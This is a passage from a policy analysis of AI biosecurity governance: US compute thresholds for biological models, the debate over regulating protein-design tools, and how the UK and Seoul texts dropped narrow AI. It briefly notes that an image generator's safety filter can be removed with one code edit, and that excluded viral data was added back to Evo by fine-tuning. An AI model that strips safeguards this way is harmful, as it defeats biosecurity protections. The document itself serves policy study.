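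A university might train a model with 100 million parameters on 250 million protein sequences, as many as Meta used for ESM-1b. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis of the order's effect on biology, assumes an average of 200 amino acids per protein, which gives 50 billion tokens. Training would then take 6 × 10^8 × 5 × 10^10, or 3 × 10^19, operations. That is less than 1/3,000 of the biological threshold, and even a hundred passes through the data would take less than 1/30 of it.

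Epoch AI looked at nearly a hundred biological models and found one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap trained this protein language model for more than five months in 2023, using 768 specialised chips. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, matching Epoch AI's figure. Its developers were in China, where an American reporting rule would have had little effect. At the time of the analysis, the biological threshold apparently did not cover any known American model.

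That changed with ESM3 in June 2024. EvolutionaryScale reports training the 98-billion-parameter model on 771 billion unique tokens, using 10^24 operations. The formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23 for a model and dataset of that size, probably because ESM3 saw much of its data more than once. Using 10^24 operations would require about 1.7 trillion tokens, or a little over two passes through the data on average. Both figures are well above the biological threshold, and the reported one is about a hundred times below the general threshold.

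NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* puts ESM3's compute at roughly 25 times that of ESM2. NVIDIA invested in EvolutionaryScale and sold the chips, so it had reasons to advertise the increase, but the ratio is plausible. It implies about 4 × 10^22 operations for ESM2, less than half the threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Against 10^23 |
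|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary university protein model | 100 million | 50 billion | 3 × 10^19 | Over 3,000 times below |
| ESM2, largest version | 15 billion | Not used here | About 4 × 10^22, from NVIDIA's ratio | About 2.5 times below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 771 billion unique | 10^24 reported; 4.5 × 10^23 from one pass | 10 or 4.5 times above |

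Evo 2 did not appear until February 2025, by which time the order was no longer in force.

The formula also shows roughly how large a model had to be to reach the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about seven billion distinct protein sequences, or 1.4 trillion tokens. A model trained once on all of them would need about 12 billion parameters to reach 10^23 operations. A much smaller model could reach that total only by training on the same data many times. In practice, only a handful of very large protein language models were above the threshold.

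Epoch AI expected more models to cross the threshold. Over a dozen were within a factor of ten of it, and Epoch found that the compute used for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, many successors would have crossed the threshold within about a year. But growth may already have been slowing. After expanding the dataset to more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that compute had scaled rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably.

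### Models that mix biology with text

The word "primarily" left a gap, which Epoch AI illustrated with Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model trained on scientific material. Its developers trained it with more than 10^23 operations, on data that included large databases of proteins and genes. But most of the data was text, so the biological threshold probably did not apply, and its training compute was far below the general threshold.

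A bigger model could be trained on much more biological data without meeting either threshold. Epoch AI considered a language model with 10^25 operations of training compute, which would typically be trained on about ten trillion tokens. Its developer could add every known protein sequence, and biology would still make up only about an eighth of the training data. Such a model might equal or surpass the specialised models that had to be reported, but its developer would not have had to report it.

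A developer could also have used the gap deliberately, by adding text to a biological dataset until it was no longer mostly biological. With a trillion tokens of protein data, the developer would have needed at least another trillion of text, which would have at least doubled the cost of training a model of the same size. A company would probably not have gone that far to avoid some paperwork. The more realistic problem was that a company would mix the two for a good scientific reason, such as letting a chemist describe a protein in English.

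The word "sequence" also narrowed the threshold. RFdiffusion learned mainly from the three-dimensional shapes of known proteins, which are not sequences in the ordinary sense. MegaSyn, the model that proposed nerve agents, works with small molecules, so it was outside the biological category.

### Is compute a good guide to biological danger?

Heim and Koessler are among the strongest defenders of compute thresholds, but they defend them for general-purpose models. They argue that more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. These correlations are loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still favour it as a first filter, partly because a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model and developers can't easily reduce it without making the model worse.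 They think regulators should then look more closely at the models it catches.

They were unsure whether this reasoning carries over to biology. They thought a threshold for a particular field makes sense only if compute tracks risk in that field and the threshold doesn't cover too many developers. They had doubts about both conditions for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2. Researchers had not established how the abilities of these tools grow with compute, and data quality matters much more for them than for chatbots. The tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would apply to a great many people.

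Heim and Koessler thought a threshold could make more sense for large models that learn from biological sequences in the way LLMs learn from text, such as ESM3. There is some evidence that scale helps these models. Epoch AI reported that xTrimoPGLM-100B did better than ESM2 on most of the benchmark tasks its developers tried. But those tasks test general skill with proteins, and a model can become much better at predicting enzyme structures without becoming any more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

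A large part of the problem is that the threshold did not distinguish between kinds of biological data. Epoch AI found that 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria. About 2% come from viruses, and only some of those are known pathogens. A company that used 10^24 operations to train a model on enzymes for laundry detergent would have had to report it. A group that trained only on the viral entries would have around five million proteins, or a billion tokens. With a billion parameters and a hundred passes through the data, its model would use about 6 × 10^20 operations, more than 150 times below the threshold. The smaller model might perform too poorly to be dangerous, but it would still be a better candidate for a biosecurity specialist's review than the enzyme model.

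The biosecurity organisation SecureBio raised the same concern about specialised tools in its comments to the government under the order, naming RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, another protein-design program, as tools that could raise the ceiling of harm. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argued that such tools might pose greater risks than chatbots and would probably need a different policy. These arguments suggest that any hazard isn't concentrated in the few models that use the most compute, though they don't establish that a particular small model is hazardous. Epoch AI later found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised ones, so a compute threshold will tend to catch protein language models first, whether or not they are riskier.

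*AI and biosecurity* (2024) agreed with the order that most biological models needed no oversight, but proposed a test based on both compute and data. The test would cover models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures. It would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data. The example compute threshold is a thousand times higher than the order's, and ESM3 would fall far below it. However, the data test is stricter than the order, since a small model trained on restricted pathogen data could qualify. Including structures would also address tools like RFdiffusion.

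A test based on sensitive data is harder to apply because someone has to judge which data is sensitive, whereas two people who disagree about biology will still calculate the same amount of compute. A crude but clear test was defensible for a rule that only required companies to describe what they were doing. A false alarm would produce a report about a harmless model. Missing a small hazardous tool was more serious, because the government would learn nothing about it and its developer would have no legal prompt to think about misuse.

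The reports were also a poor fit for biology because they asked how developers protected their model weights from theft. Epoch AI noted that the vast majority of biological models in its dataset were free to download, including their weights, so the developers of those models would have little to report about protecting them.

### The proposed rule and the end of the order

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September it proposed replacing this single survey with regular reporting. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of relevant activities planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions.

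The draft regulation kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the biological one. BIS wrote in its explanation that models "trained on primarily biological sequence data" above 10^23 would be "addressed in a separate survey". It did not say when it would send that survey, who would receive it or what it would ask. A biological model would have been subject to the regular reporting rule only if it exceeded 10^26, about a hundred times the compute used to train ESM3.

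BIS gave no reason for separating the two. It may have wanted to ask biologists different questions, which would have been sensible. The separation also made the rule easier to justify. BIS had to consider the burden on small organisations, and it certified that the effect would not be significant. Its reason was that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and all of them were well-resourced technology companies. It could not have been as confident about a threshold that cost roughly $70,000 to cross, especially as that cost was falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years.

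The public had until 11 October to comment. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which was based on a copy from November. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the biological threshold less than fifteen months after it was created.

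It is unclear whether any developer of a biological model ever reported under it. EvolutionaryScale is the obvious candidate, because it was an American company and released ESM3 while the order was in force. But BIS did not name the companies it surveyed in January 2024, and the survey went out five months before ESM3's release. BIS also promised to keep the information it collected confidential, so the lack of a public report is only weak evidence that nobody filed one.

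## Should frontier safety rules cover hazardous narrow systems?

Researchers had been arguing for more than a year about whether biological models needed stricter rules when the American reporting threshold for them lapsed. They disagreed about whether checks should be required before a specialised tool's release, which tools needed them, and who should do the checking.

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023), published in the month of the Bletchley summit, gave four reasons why these tools would be hard to regulate. There was no agreement on which ones were dangerous, they needed little computing power, their developers were scattered across universities and start-ups in many countries, and most of those developers released their models freely. Both supporters and opponents of covering these tools have since relied on these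 facts, because a tool that needs little computing power and that anyone can copy is both more worrying and harder to regulate.

### The case for covering them

The simplest argument for covering narrow systems is that the harm a model can do depends on its dangerous abilities, not on how many other abilities it has. Legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and colleagues made this case in *AI and biosecurity*, noting that a model able to design a harmless virus for gene therapy could also help design one that causes worse disease and evades vaccines. They wanted the law to require an independent evaluation before anyone released the most advanced biological models.

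Bloomfield and colleagues noted that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to handle live Ebola virus safely or to protect volunteers in experiments. They expected promises to work poorly for AI models too, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and model developers often know little about biosecurity.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefence researcher who had called regulation premature after the MegaSyn experiment, still thought so in 2024. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) quotes her as saying, "We absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating the models.

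*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that existing tools posed no immediate risk. It found that even AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well in drug-design software than structures measured by experiment, partly because the model does not account for acidity, temperature or the binding of ions. Data on harmful agents was scarce and expensive to produce. An attacker would also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and hardly anyone had studied how AI tools affected those later steps.

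This is good evidence against alarm about the tools of 2024, but a model that is mediocre at drug design can still be good at something dangerous. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed worrying abilities and judged that scientists had fully demonstrated and validated only one of them, generating virus variants that evade immunity.

Peppin and colleagues thought the danger overstated, but they still advised paying attention to models built or fine-tuned for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models". Anderljung and colleagues had proposed almost the reverse in July 2023.

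Another argument for early checks is that cheap, open tools can spread before anyone has tested them. Moulange and colleagues calculated that RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts protein structures, took four weeks to train on eight chips. That would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices and used roughly 270 times less computing than the American threshold for biological models.

To limit misuse, the genome model Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. They then published the model's weights. Within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those scientists used a harmless family of viruses, and the episode is not evidence that the altered model could do anything dangerous. But it suggests that leaving out data offers little protection once anyone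 can add it back.

Low cost is also a good reason to doubt that a rule would work. Moulange and colleagues warned that a regulator would have to track many small developers, some of whom could move to a country without the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues were more hopeful about the biggest models. They examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 83% had authors in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. Eighteen of the 20 models that used the most computing power had an American author. A few national laws could therefore cover most of the large models but would do much less about a $10,000 model, which a group almost anywhere could build.

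It is also unclear who is responsible for these tools if frontier rules leave them out. Anderljung and colleagues had relied on existing law to deal with foreseeable harm, but Moulange and colleagues found large gaps in it. The US Commerce Department's export controls exempt most software that is freely available online, and nearly all open-source licences disclaim liability for misuse. In 2024, Halstead found no American regulation that required developers to assess the risks of a biological tool or to withhold one that seemed too dangerous. Britain had no requirements aimed at such tools.

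One could reply that the officials who already oversee risky pathogen research should do this job. They know the biology and have long experience with experiments that could be useful to an attacker. Pannu and colleagues note that in May 2024 the White House's science office recommended oversight of computational models that could help someone design dangerous pathogens. But this was a recommendation, and the people who made it were out of office eight months later.

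### The case against

Narrow systems may be too varied for a single rule. Smith, Rose and colleagues made this point in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. A test of whether a protein-design tool could design new toxins would be useless for a tool that assembles genomes.

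They also thought it too early to say which tools were riskiest, because nobody knew which step in making a biological weapon was the hardest. A poorly equipped group might benefit most from software that reduces the number of experiments it needs, while a state programme might gain more from better designs.

A definition of hazardous narrow systems can easily cover far too much. Rosetta Commons (2025), a collaboration of protein-modelling laboratories, responded to an American request for information about chemical and biological AI models. The request defined these as models that can aid "the analysis, prediction, or generation" of new sequences, structures or functions. Nearly every model in the field fits that definition, and most are harmless.

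A rule could avoid this problem by matching its controls to what each system can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* sorts biological AI into tiers of risk and suggests controls for each kind of use. For AI that runs laboratory experiments, it suggests human authorisation and logs of the system's actions. For tools that rewrite genes, it suggests screening DNA orders by what the sequence does. This is more sensible than using one definition for everything, though someone would still have to sort more than a thousand tools.

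Methods for testing chatbots also work badly for design tools. Testers usually ask a chatbot for information that experts already have, so that someone can check the answers. Halstead pointed out that testing a design tool may require asking it for something new and dangerous, then making it in a laboratory to see whether it works. Smith and colleagues added that the test could teach an attacker how to use the tool.

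Safeguards have a similar problem, because the developer of a freely downloaded program cannot monitor its users. Users can also easily remove any filter in the program. Moulange and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose users can disable the safety filter by deleting one line of code.

Pannu and colleagues accepted that chatbot tests would not work for biological models, but argued for building different ones. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 had adapted ProteinGym, an existing set of computer-based prediction tasks, for their biosecurity evaluation. Testers can also use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested checking whether AI-run robots could make a benign virus by themselves. It is hard to know how closely a stand-in resembles the real task, because finding out would require the experiments that testers are trying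 to avoid.

Universities would bear much of the burden of such rules. Moulange and colleagues observed that small developers often lack the money and expertise for strong cybersecurity, and that hosting a model online can cost too much for a non-commercial group. Open release also lets other scientists reproduce results and improve on them.

Rules written for big companies could be especially hard for a small laboratory to follow. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI, such as "safe and secure", and make them more specific later. They assumed that frontier developers could handle the uncertainty. A doctoral student with a new protein model, unlike OpenAI, has no lawyers to work out what such a principle requires.

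Bloomfield and colleagues tried to protect academics by covering very few models, favouring open release by default, and asking for enough public money to make reviews quick. Covering so few models would exempt nearly everyone, but also many of the cheap tools that make the case for early checks strong. A $10,000 tool trained on public data would be exempt under their test of computing and data, however well it worked.

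A wider scope could also spread a regulator's experts too thinly. Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators had limited expertise even for general-purpose systems, and urged governments to build it up quickly. Each added narrow field would need its own specialists. This objection is strong against regulating narrow AI as a whole but weaker against adding biology, because a government that tests chatbots for help with pathogens needs biologists anyway.

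### What the protein designers wanted

The people who build these tools held their own summit in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before Bletchley. The Institute for Protein Design reported in *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023) that the meeting would lead to voluntary guidelines for researchers who apply AI to proteins.

The guidelines came out in March 2024 as a statement of values and commitments. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed it. They included David Baker, the institute's director, the Harvard geneticist George Church and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* later put the number at over 170. Among other things, the signatories agreed to:

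- review new AI models for safety and security before releasing them;
- buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders;
- report concerning research practices;
- do their research openly, limiting access only when a system presents "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

GeekWire compared the process to the Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. But Pannu and colleagues, two of whom had signed in support, noted that the signatories had not defined the dangerous capabilities they had promised to test for or discussed standards for testing. The scientists also signed as individuals, so their universities had made no commitments.

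On regulation, the signatories emphasised the manufacture of synthetic DNA. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they called it "a key biosecurity checkpoint", since a protein designed on a computer cannot do harm until somebody makes it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in a post reproduced by DailyAI, writing that governments should regulate the machines that synthesise proteins, "not the AI research itself". He added that he had promoted the idea at the British summit. If so, at least one participant raised protein design at Bletchley, although the published session summaries do not mention it.

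Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the customer used a design tool, a chatbot or a textbook, and it leaves nearly all research unaffected. Halstead wanted it to be mandatory. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, also thought restrictions on physical materials might be warranted where open models help people create dangerous objects, but it found too little evidence at the time to justify restricting the models' weights.

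Bloomfield and colleagues strongly supported mandatory screening but did not think it was enough. When they wrote, in August 2024, no country legally required it, and an American directive applied only to researchers with federal funding. Skilled people might also be able to get around the suppliers. Halstead shared Sandbrink's worry that screening could miss novel designs. Twist Bioscience's *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a report on the protein designers' follow-up meeting in January 2025, recommends work on screening that can withstand AI-designed sequences.

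These weaknesses are an argument for checking both the models and the orders. They don't show that checking models would work any better.

### Proposals in between

Most of the practical proposals lie between leaving narrow tools alone and licensing them like frontier models. Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures, from export controls to watermarks in biological designs, and picked out seven as particularly promising:

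- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- giving users a way to report problems;
- structured access, in which a developer keeps the model on a server and controls who can do what with it;
- checking customers' identities;
- synthesis screening;
- securing laboratory equipment;
- publicly funded systems for sharing models safely.

Only the first of these requires anyone to judge a model's abilities directly, and two are about physical laboratories and materials. Structured access and identity checks do not work if the developer has already published the weights. Few university groups could afford to run a secure service for thousands of users instead, so public funding matters.

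Other researchers developed some of these ideas further:

| Proposal | Tools covered | What would happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular risk assessments (Halstead; Smith and colleagues) | A broad range | Officials review published research and consult experts | May find a danger only after release |
| Named capabilities (Pannu and colleagues) | Biological models, tested first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic | Developers run standard tests before release | Most of the tests still had to be designed |
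| Advanced models only (Bloomfield and colleagues) | Very large models and those trained on sensitive data | A government agency arranges an independent evaluation and can impose restrictions | Misses small tools trained on public data |
| Managed access (NTI) | Biological design tools | Different users get different levels of access | Comes too late for tools already released openly |

The risk assessments are the most modest proposal. Officials would read what scientists had already published about a tool and would create no new dangerous knowledge, though Halstead thought they should keep the results private. Smith and colleagues wrote that if a review identified a worrying type of tool and the literature left important questions open, specialists could probe some examples and use what they learned to write automated tests for later models.

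The same group explained its caution in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, arguing that nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write regulation with the right scope. In the meantime, it wanted voluntary guidelines and research into safeguards built into the tools, such as refusing inputs related to pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

Pannu and colleagues based their list on decades of policy for risky biological research. Testers would ask, for instance, whether a model could help make a pathogen more transmissible, whichever pathogen it was. The researchers rejected the usual approach of listing dangerous organisms, partly because biologists can now move traits between organisms. They wanted developers to decide in advance what score would be unacceptable and how to respond to it, such as by removing data, restricting access or asking the government to weigh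 the risks and benefits.

A list of capabilities handles the variety of narrow tools much better than a definition of "narrow AI". The line between narrow and general models also matters less, because testers could use different methods to look for the same ability in a chatbot and in a protein model. The British scope of 2023 was based on the same logic but didn't specify the capabilities.

### What evidence could settle

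Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could measure how much a design tool helps a trained scientist with a harmless task, compared with the scientist's existing software. They could run altered sequences through screening programs without making anything. They could use harmless viruses to test how much a model relearns when someone adds back the data its developers removed. A trial of publicly funded hosting would give both sides a better estimate of the cost to universities than they have now.

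Halstead expected much of the research on these risks to stay unpublished or heavily redacted, for fear of helping an attacker. A government might then know that a tool was dangerous, but the academics it wanted to regulate would have to trust its judgment without seeing all the evidence.

Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed with Bloomfield and colleagues mainly about how much proof a government needs before it acts, so more evidence would only partly settle the dispute. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted, as she did, that the models of 2024 might be unable to contribute much to a pandemic. They wanted rules in place before that changed, whereas she wanted to understand the capability first. The answer depends on how one weighs delayed medicines against a small chance of an enormous disaster.

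The remaining question is how to divide the work between agencies. An AI regulator knows how to test models but may know little about viruses, while a biosafety agency has the opposite problem. Bloomfield and colleagues did not choose a lead agency, but wanted whichever agency led to work with the American AI Safety Institute. For Britain, Smith and colleagues wanted the science department to lead and its AI Safety Institute to assess the tools. Yet another body could handle synthesis screening.

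Someone can therefore think that virus-design tools need oversight and still want to keep them out of frontier rules, which governments wrote with a few rich companies in mind. But that focus is a good reason to leave the tools out only if another regulator has agreed to oversee them. In January 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) was still calling for "vigilant oversight and structured monitoring".

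## When did international efforts drop narrow systems?

Governments dropped dangerous narrow systems from their main AI safety agreements in the spring of 2024. On 9 February, Britain's AI Safety Institute still listed dangerous specialised models among the systems it was set up to evaluate. On 21 May, the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments from 16 AI developers that covered only general-purpose models. The scientific report that countries had agreed at Bletchley to support was published the same month and excluded narrow AI from its scope.

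Those are the formal dates, but in practice most of what governments agreed at Bletchley had been about frontier models from the start, and Britain had left narrow systems out of its plans for new law by early February. Some of the documents explicitly exclude narrow AI, so the developer of a virus-design tool has no duties under them. Others don't mention it, which leaves room for argument about whether they cover it.

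### What Britain kept after the summit

The British government reused the summit's wording for its new institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament in November, states that the institute's scope includes narrow AI designed for a specific task "if the narrow system has high potential for harm", and that this matches the scope of the summit.

They put this under the heading "Advanced/frontier AI". The Bletchley Declaration is ambiguous about whether hazardous narrow systems are part of the frontier or a separate category, and this entry suggests they are part of it. But officials called both terms contested and said they would work on clearer definitions. "High potential for harm" is also broader than the summit's "dangerous capabilities", since it could cover software that misreads cancer scans, which could do great harm but would be of no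 use to a terrorist.

The institute's plans suited chatbots better than design tools. Officials wanted its early tests to measure how much AI could help malicious people with biology, chemistry, hacking and disinformation. They were most interested in abilities that "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". They expected this work to depend on access to frontier systems, which the leading companies had promised to provide.

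Access was less of a problem for biology, because the institute could have downloaded most design tools. Officials also argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. That argument applies at least as strongly to a program that might design a pathogen as to a chatbot.

### Narrow AI in the plans for regulation

The clearer definitions came on 6 February 2024, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a public consultation. Officials distinguished three types of AI:

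- Highly capable general-purpose AI means foundation models that meet the summit's definition of frontier AI.
- Highly capable narrow AI means foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, "normally within a specific field such as biology", and match or exceed the most advanced models.
- Agentic AI means systems that complete long tasks with many steps. They can use tools, including narrow AI models.

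Officials still used biology as their example and still expected general systems to use narrow ones as tools. But they now asked whether a narrow system was among the best, instead of whether it was dangerous, as they had in September 2023. A model that designs enzymes for laundry detergent could therefore qualify if it was good enough, and a mediocre tool might not, even if it could help someone make a toxin. Officials didn't explain whether "today's most advanced models" meant other biological models or models of every kind.

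The new category covered only foundation models, which the same paper's glossary describes as adaptable to a wide range of tasks. By that definition, a foundation model that can do only a few things is nearly a contradiction. The protein language model ESM-2 might fit, since biologists adapt it to many problems within one field, but MegaSyn, the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents, probably would not. Yet officials warned in the paper's introduction that someone could misuse "a model designed for drug discovery" to create harmful compounds. They had not included that example in their discussion paper for the summit.

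They then argued that Britain would eventually need binding requirements for the small number of companies developing the most powerful general-purpose systems. They suggested identifying these systems by a combination of training compute and tests of capability in risky fields.

Officials said they concentrated on general-purpose developers because these developers "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". A flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm in both healthcare and recruitment, and no single regulator was responsible for the model. The organisations using the model might not be able to find the flaw. Officials thought narrow systems were more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit.

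This is close to what Clifford had told MPs in November, and to the reason Anderljung and colleagues had given for excluding narrow models. The reasoning works reasonably well for software that reads X-rays, which a health regulator would expect to deal with, but much less well for a protein-design tool. A medicines regulator would check a drug designed with the tool but would have no obvious reason to inspect the tool itself, and officials did not name a regulator that would.

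In February 2024, the British government wrote that narrow systems with potentially dangerous capabilities might need "a different set of interventions", that it would keep gathering evidence, and that it might later give their developers new responsibilities. These systems were therefore still within the British framework, but the government had postponed any new duties for their developers.

In November, officials wrote that the institute would examine, evaluate and test "new types of AI". In the February response, they changed this to "new frontier AI systems" in a nearly identical sentence, and the glossary defines frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, the change removed narrow systems from the institute's work. It was probably loose drafting, because the institute contradicted it three days later.

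### What the institute planned to test

The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations on 9 February and wrote that advanced AI included "highly capable narrow AI models that could cause harm in specific domains". This wording restored the criterion of potential harm that the consultation response had dropped. The document is the last of the British texts to include narrow systems so plainly.

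The institute described four ways of testing a model:

- Automated tests put sets of questions to a model and score its answers.
- In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model, probing its abilities and trying to get past its safeguards.
- Uplift studies measure how much a model helps someone with a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search.
- Agent tests examine systems that make plans and use tools such as web browsers.

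Question sets and agent tests are of little use for testing a protein-design program, which cannot answer questions in English or browse the web. An uplift study could work if testers gave the program to trained biologists and compared the results with those from their usual software. But the institute wrote about lowering barriers for "bad actors" and reported no such study.

Nearly all its examples were about language models. In one, its researchers asked a series of LLMs 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% in the two years to 2023. The test showed a large improvement in chatbots' knowledge of microbiology, but it did not measure what a specialist could do with a design tool.

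The institute did test image generators, one kind of system that British officials had called narrow. It repeated an earlier study and found that newer models still produced stereotyped pictures. But the researchers were looking for bias, which the government had left to other bodies when it set the summit's scope.

The institute could not test every model released, so it estimated which ones were likely to have harmful abilities, based partly on the compute used to train them and partly on how easily people could get hold of them. These measures conflicted for biological design tools, which would rank low on compute but high on accessibility. The institute called the measures provisional and intended to replace them with more rigorous ones.

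The AI Safety Institute was also small. It had about two dozen researchers in February and just over 30 technical staff by its fourth progress report that spring. In that report, its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the science department had employed only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. An institute that small could easily have spent all its time on the big companies' next models without anyone deciding to ignore biology tools.

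### The Seoul texts

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced four relevant texts, only one of which excludes narrow systems.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) excludes narrow systems. The 16 developers that accepted the commitments included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable and explain how the developer meant to stay below them. A developer would not build or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

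The commitments repeat the British definition of frontier AI almost word for word, beginning with "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems". They omit the clause on specific narrow AI that followed the definition in both the summit introduction and the Bletchley Declaration. A final note limits the commitments to "frontier AI models or systems only".

The word "only" matters most for a company such as Google, which builds both chatbots and protein models. Google had to decide how much help with weapons would be too much from its chatbot, but it made no promise about a protein model that fell outside the definition. The developers also agreed to consider the context in which they deployed a model, so they had good reason to test a chatbot together with any protein-design program it could run.

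More organisations accepted the commitments by February 2025. The UK government's log of updates records the additions and no change to the definition.

The governments' own texts are less definite. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an attached statement of intent, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement the next day. All three texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None mentions narrow AI or defines frontier AI. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but is not on either list.

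In the Seoul Declaration, leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and noted the companies' commitments in the same sentence. They were probably using the companies' definition, which would leave narrow systems out. However, they also supported putting the G7's code of conduct into practice. That code is not limited to general-purpose systems, so one could argue that the leaders endorsed some duties for the makers of advanced protein tools.

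The ministers began more broadly, with "the full spectrum of AI risks" from "current and frontier AI models or systems". A protein-design tool already in use is a current AI system, and the ministers encouraged everyone involved with such systems to assess and reduce the harm the systems might do.

But the ministers' more specific plans were about frontier models. They recognised that governments had a role in managing these models' risks and promoting outside tests of them, and they planned to work out, before the French summit, at what point a model's risks would become severe. They put biological and chemical weapons in this part of the statement, describing the danger as a frontier model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using them.

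Ministers at Seoul treated biology as a risk to test general-purpose models for, whereas at Bletchley it had been the reason to look beyond those models. Their emphasis on non-state actors also did not clearly cover Sandbrink's worry about experts using design tools.

In the statement of intent, the ten countries and the EU set out an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They suggested that it might share information about models, monitor incidents, and exchange or jointly create tests and datasets. They praised the national safety institutes for their work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems". A free design tool on a university website is publicly available, so this wording would not prevent the institutes from exchanging tests for biological models, although they would first need to have such tests.

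### The scientific report

The UK government announced the scientific report at Bletchley as a report on frontier AI. In the institute's founding paper, published the same month, officials described it as a report on "advanced AI", a term they had just broadened to include hazardous narrow systems. This left some room for the report to cover those systems.

The British government had chosen Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair the report. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February, gave the chair the final say on scope. A panel of experts nominated by the countries at the summit and by the United Nations would advise him, and Bengio later credited the panel with "initially shaping the report's scope". No government formally decided to leave narrow AI out, though the governments' nominees had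 a chance to object.

Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2024) published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May, in time for the Seoul summit. The 75 contributors wrote that it "does not address risks from 'narrow AI'", which they defined as AI trained for a very limited task. They said they concentrated on general-purpose AI because they had little time, progress there had been fastest, and its risks were "less studied and understood".

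They acknowledged that narrow AI could be dangerous too, and drew on evidence about it in places. Their examples were biased hiring decisions, car crashes, harmful medical recommendations and autonomous weapons, and they noted that other forums covered such topics. Their examples did not include AI models for bioengineering, which the British had used as an example eight months earlier.

Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) still excluded narrow systems from the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. By then they had 96 contributors and had worked on the subject for more than a year. They no longer gave time as a reason for the exclusion, but they kept the other two reasons. They added that "the scope of potential future reports is not yet decided."

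The need to study the least understood risks first is a weak reason for leaving out biological tools. Researchers had studied these tools much less than chatbots, as the National Academies noted in 2025, so it was a good reason to study them early. It is a better reason for leaving out hiring software and self-driving cars, which regulators and researchers had studied for years.

### AlphaFold becomes general-purpose

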